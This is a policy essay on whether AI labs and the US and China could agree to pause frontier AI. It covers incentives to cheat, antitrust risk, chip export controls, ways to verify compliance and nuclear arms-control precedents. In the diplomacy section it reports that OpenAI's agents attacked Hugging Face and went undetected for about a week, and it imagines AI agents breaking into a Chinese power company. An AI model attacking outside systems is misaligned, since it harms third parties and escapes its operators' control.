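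Nobody has measured whether a pause by one company would raise or lower the danger. Amodei admits that being in the lead speeds up the whole field, which suggests that the danger would fall somewhat if the leader stopped. It could still rise if the leader's safety work keeps its rivals careful.

### When companies can watch each other

Real companies could change their decisions during the contest. Suppose it lasts 24 months, the payoffs build up evenly, and both companies are racing with *V* at 400. Company A pauses for three months to see whether B will follow. If B does not, A resumes, having lost about 1.1 (9 × 3/24). If B does, A gains 63 over the remaining 21 months (72 × 21/24). The pause is worth trying if B has at least a 2 percent chance of following. This calculation favors the pause too much, because A might remain three months behind after resuming, but it shows why A loses much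 less under Irving's version than by stopping for good.

A's threat to resume also gives B a reason to pause too. If B cares only about profit and A will never resume, B gets 81 by racing alone. If A will resume, B can expect only 42 from racing but 50 from pausing.

Once both companies have paused, whether the pause lasts depends on how quickly each would notice the other cheating. If a profit-seeking company secretly resumes development, it gains at a rate of 31 per 24 months until the other finds out, then loses at a rate of 8 per 24 months because both are racing again. At the start of the contest, cheating leaves the company better off only if discovery takes more than about five months. Embedded evaluators who could report a secret training run within a month would remove the incentive to cheat.

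But the temptation to cheat returns near the end, when a company has little left to lose. Even if discovery takes only a month, a company gains by cheating once fewer than about five months remain. This is a serious problem for Plan C, which schedules the pause for that period. The companies would also have had no practice at pausing. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, treats the ability to restrain development as one of three requirements for building advanced AI safely, alongside progress on safety and the ability to judge risk. A short pause now would test that ability while mistakes are still likely to be survivable.

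### What happened when companies held back

AI companies have held back several times, though usually by delaying a release rather than by stopping research:

| When | Who held back | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI delayed the full version of its GPT-2 model for nine months, fearing misuse | Two graduate students published their own version after six months |
| 2022 | Anthropic kept the first version of Claude for safety research | OpenAI released ChatGPT in November and took most of the market |
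| August 2026 | OpenAI paused some work on Astra | Anthropic had just insisted that it did not need to slow down |
| November 2026 | Anthropic delayed its next training run | It is too early to tell |

The cases from 2019 and 2022 support Alexander's view, since competitors used the time to catch up or get ahead. But they are poor tests of Irving's idea. Neither company said it was waiting for others to join or that it would resume if they did not, so rivals had nothing to gain by holding back too.

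Less demanding safety measures have spread more easily between companies. Within days of Amodei promising to admit embedded evaluators, Altman did the same, and CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, thinks Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. But admitting an evaluator sets a company back far less than falling behind its rivals would, so this is only weak evidence that rivals would copy a pause.

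### How long a lead lasts

A company that refuses to fall behind can pause only for as long as its lead lasts. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and its main rivals took roughly nine months to a year to match it. OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable one four months later. CA23, a pseudonymous critic of Anthropic, thinks the company's real strategy is to race to the most capable AI it can control and then use its lead to work on alignment. CA23 expects that lead to last less than a month.

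A one-month pause would reduce the risk very little at the rates of safety progress that Bostrom considers. If the risk is 20 percent and research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, one month lowers it by about 0.2 percentage points. If AI made alignment research ten times faster, the month would lower it by about 1.7 points. That is a worthwhile gain, but it still leaves a risk of more than 18 percent.

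A joint pause could last longer than a pause by one company, because its members would only need to stay ahead of companies outside it. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind stopped together, they could wait until Meta, SpaceXAI or a Chinese developer had nearly caught up. This is the best argument for Plan C over a pause by one company, but it means the plan depends on the cooperation that Buterin doubts.

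### Whether competition law forbids an agreement

A company may stop its research on its own, but agreeing with competitors to stop is legally risky. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually rule against deals between rivals to limit output. A company that violates the act can be fined $100 million, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

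A safety motive may not protect companies from antitrust law if they agree to pause together. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because it feared that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. Antitrust law also covers agreements about research. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the carmakers settled. Courts might view an AI pause more favourably because it would hold back a dangerous product rather than a protective one, but no company's lawyers could be sure of that.

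Even a public offer can cause legal trouble. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupons, of inviting its only rival to collude. The head of Valassis had told investors that the company would raise prices, but would return to its price war if the rival did not raise its prices too. Irving's conditional pause has a similar structure. A company would be safer legally if it announced a pause without mentioning its rivals, but the rivals would then have less reason to follow.

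The government can remove most of this antitrust risk. Companies can legally lobby together for a law that would bind them all. The Defense Production Act also lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. In 2020 the first Trump administration used the act to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. A deal between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to stop training would be legally risky if made privately but could be lawful if Washington sponsored it.

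## Whether rival countries could agree to a pause and check it

The US government could sponsor a pause that bound every American company but left Chinese companies free to continue. This is why Amodei wants democracies to slow down by no more than their lead over China. In the September essay, which *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes, he argues that Chinese developers would run the alignment risks that American companies were trying to prevent, and that if they avoided disaster, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

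Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but questions what the lead consists of. A country with better benchmark scores still needs factories, minerals and engineers to build drones. He thinks Amodei contradicts himself by fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that it would obey Beijing. That criticism is a little unfair, since Amodei's two reasons cover both possibilities.

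### How long a pause the lead allows

Most estimates of the American lead over Chinese models are between four and nine months. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* gives the lowest figure, four months, from a Mozilla report. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that the gap could grow to nine months.

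Other measures compare test scores. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3 percent by October. These percentages are a poor guide to the gap in time, because scores bunch together when the best models approach the top of a test.

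The estimates are also based mostly on publicly available models. American companies have stronger ones that they have not released, so their real lead may be longer. That lead could disappear suddenly if someone stole one of those models.

Suppose two countries have been advancing equally fast, with the leader *L* months ahead. If the leader slows to a fraction *f* of its former pace and the follower does not slow down, then

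time until the follower catches up = *L* / (1 − *f*)

| Lead | Full halt | Half speed | Full halt that keeps three months of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 1 month |
| 7 months | 7 months | 14 months | 4 months |
| 9 months | 9 months | 18 months | 6 months |

A slowdown to half speed can last twice as long as a halt, but it gains no more time for safety work. Fourteen months at half speed delays dangerous models by seven months, the same as a seven-month halt, because the leader still makes seven months' progress. Even a nine-month lead would not provide the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain, let alone the many years that Lifland thinks necessary. To gain that much time, democracies need a longer lead or an agreement with China, and Amodei wants them to pursue both.

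The formula may underestimate the time available. *America First* suggests that the United States might be able to slow down alone, because no other country can produce a frontier model. Chinese companies learn from American research and train their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation), so they would have less to copy if American models stopped improving. But they would catch up sooner if their own models began to speed up their research.

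### Chip export controls

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, though it has revised the rules several times. With fewer chips, Chinese companies can do fewer experiments and smaller training runs. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said that of the factors the United States can control, access to chips and chipmaking tools matters most to China's catching up.

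The gap between the United States and China is far larger in hardware than in models. The Decoder reports that Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei would have only 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic attributes the small gap in models partly to smuggled chips and Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November targets those data centres. Advanced chips now need a licence if they go to data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to this computing power entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown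 threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Such a delay would lengthen the American lead, but the estimate is one company's guess about the worst case.

Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations supported the chip controls in January 2023 because they might give the United States a big lead. He later came to argue that they had failed, as he explained to The Wire China. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra asks where China would be if it had the chips as well as the talent and the energy. Both could be right, since a lead of four to nine months is smaller than Mallaby hoped for, but without the controls there might be no lead at all.

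Critics also think the controls make an agreement harder. If the controls stayed in place during a pause, China would be agreeing to remain behind. Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will never accept permanent second place, and that the United States should threaten to restrict trade to get a deal that binds both sides. Such a threat might get China to negotiate, but it would not persuade China that the United States would keep its own promises. A very large American lead could also be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from the research group FP Analytics that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought American companies were close to a lasting advantage.

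The controls also affect how easily anyone could check a pause. Inspectors can count chips fairly well as long as a few factories outside China make most of the best ones. But the harder it is for China to buy those chips, the more reason it has to build its own factories, whose output foreigners would struggle to count. The United States could instead offer to sell more chips in return for limits it could verify. Amodei's plan leaves little room for that bargain, because he wants to cooperate with China on safety while "holding the line" on exports.

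### China's response

Two days after Amodei's essay appeared, TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reported that the Chinese government had dismissed the calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said confrontation and malicious competition would only disrupt the global governance of AI.

The Chinese complaint has some basis. Amodei had called a Chinese lead a "grave danger" and proposed a slowdown that would keep America ahead, while Trump was telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins". But one can object to those terms without objecting to all limits.

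China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for AI to remain under human control, but it also calls for every country to have an equal right to develop AI and opposes exclusive groups that hold others back. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, possibly based in Shanghai. Neither proposal includes a pause or a limit on training.

Some Chinese researchers have gone further. In March 2024, Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and other Chinese scientists met Western colleagues, including Bengio, in Beijing. They agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. This is close to Amodei's principle against full recursive self-improvement but came more than two years earlier. However, the scientists were not speaking for their governments.

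Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, questions the assumption that Beijing would never cooperate and thinks American companies feel the most pressure from one another. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the technology industry has used fear of China to win military partnerships and lighter regulation. Both are reasons to be suspicious when a company says China leaves it no choice. They are weaker evidence that China would stop, because a country that is catching up has more to gain by waiting before it agrees to a halt.

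### Checking compliance without trust

Each government would have to assume that the other might cheat. Several methods could help it find out, but all of them have gaps:

| Method | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres | Prohibited training at declared sites | Sites that nobody has declared |
| Monitoring power use, including by satellite | Large sites that are new or unusually busy | Small sites, and what the chips at large ones are doing |
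| Tracking chip supply | How many chips a country should have | Smuggled chips, old stock and secret domestic production |
| Intelligence | Hidden projects and the orders behind them | Projects that few people know about |
| Whistleblowers | Cheating that looks legitimate from outside | Projects whose staff are loyal or afraid |

Power use is most helpful for finding the largest training runs. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training and needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. Training a model in 100 days would therefore take roughly:

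| Operations | H100 chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 290 | 0.4 megawatts |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| 10^27 | 290,000 | 400 megawatts |

A data center drawing 400 megawatts, enough to supply a few hundred thousand homes, would be hard to hide. But a training run at the limit of 10^24 operations in MIRI's draft agreement could draw as little as 0.4 megawatts, about what a large supermarket uses, so power monitoring could not enforce that limit. Newer chips make the problem worse because they do more work for the same power.

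*Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes a simpler rule, under which the United States and China would limit how many gigawatts of new data centres they build. Satellites could check this fairly easily. However, existing data centres would keep running, and their owners could install better chips.

Small errors in tracking chips could also matter. If a country had the equivalent of five million H100s and inspectors lost track of 2 percent, the missing 100,000 could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about a month. Controls built into the chips, like those Buterin proposes, would work only on chips that have them.

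Inspectors inside a data centre could check records and rerun samples of the computing work. Pretraining is relatively easy to recognise because thousands of chips constantly exchange data. Reinforcement learning is harder to spot because much of it consists of running a model, which companies also do to serve customers. Closer inspection might expose more commercial and military secrets, so governments would want to limit inspectors' access.

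A country that cheated would have to evade every detection method. If four methods each had a 40 percent chance of catching a hidden project within a year, and their failures were independent, the chance that at least one would catch it would be 87 percent (1 − 0.6^4). The true figure would probably be lower, because a country that hides its chips well is also likely to choose its staff carefully.

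Amodei describes several possible levels of agreement, according to ABC News. The most feasible, in his view, is a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses such as building biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. He argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage, and compares the speed limit to Cold War caps on missiles.

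The comparison with nuclear arms control works better for the politics of a pause than for verification. Satellite images can help count missile silos, but they cannot show whether a company is using its newest model to improve the next one. Checking that would require something like evaluators embedded in the other country's companies. Each side would give up more under a complete halt to large training runs, but a halt would be easier to verify because any such run would be a violation.

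### Two nuclear precedents

Some experts favour an AI deal modelled on nuclear arms control (Fortune, 2026). Verification of nuclear arms agreements has sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed.

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991, and each side sent inspectors to the other's bases. American inspectors also monitored the gates of a missile factory in the Russian town of Votkinsk for 13 years. The inspections ended in 2001. Russia later developed a missile that the United States said broke the treaty. American intelligence detected the missile, but Russia did not give it up, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

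The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbade Iraq to build nuclear weapons, but Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly at Tuwaitha, its main nuclear research centre. International inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha but saw only what Iraq had declared. They discovered the programme's scale, with a defector's help, only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency introduced rules that give inspectors more access to undeclared places, but the rules apply only in countries that accept them.

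AI training is closer to the Iraqi case. The 1987 treaty banned a whole class of missile, so finding one was enough to prove a violation. Finding a chip would not be enough, because the same chip can run a permitted medical program or a prohibited training run. Anyone who trained a model secretly could also copy it in minutes. Iraq worked on its bomb for years without finishing, but a hidden training run might take only a few months, so inspectors would have to find it much sooner.

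### The diplomacy so far

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, the two governments agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round due in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match except that the White House calls the subject "Super Intelligence". At the summit, Xi said that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Before the visit, the Center for American Progress had urged both sides to discuss loss of control and ways to moderate the speed of development, but the AI clauses in the two statements mention neither.

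The incident channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese leaders might think the US government had ordered it. But a government can pass on only what it knows, and OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their first hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972.

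Six other countries, including France and Canada, signed a broader agreement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on 9 November. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Without the two leading countries, even strict terms could not stop the race.

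Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reports that on 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, gave countries a year to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Guterres cannot compel them, and Trump had rejected "robust regulation" four days earlier. If countries met the deadline, they would have a framework about four months before OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher, but they would still have to build the means to check compliance.

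Lifland favours an early American pause, partly to show China that the United States is serious. If the United States had a seven-month lead and paused for three months, it would still be four months ahead if China carried on at full speed. Three months is very little time to negotiate an arms-control treaty, but it might be enough to find out whether Beijing would stop too.
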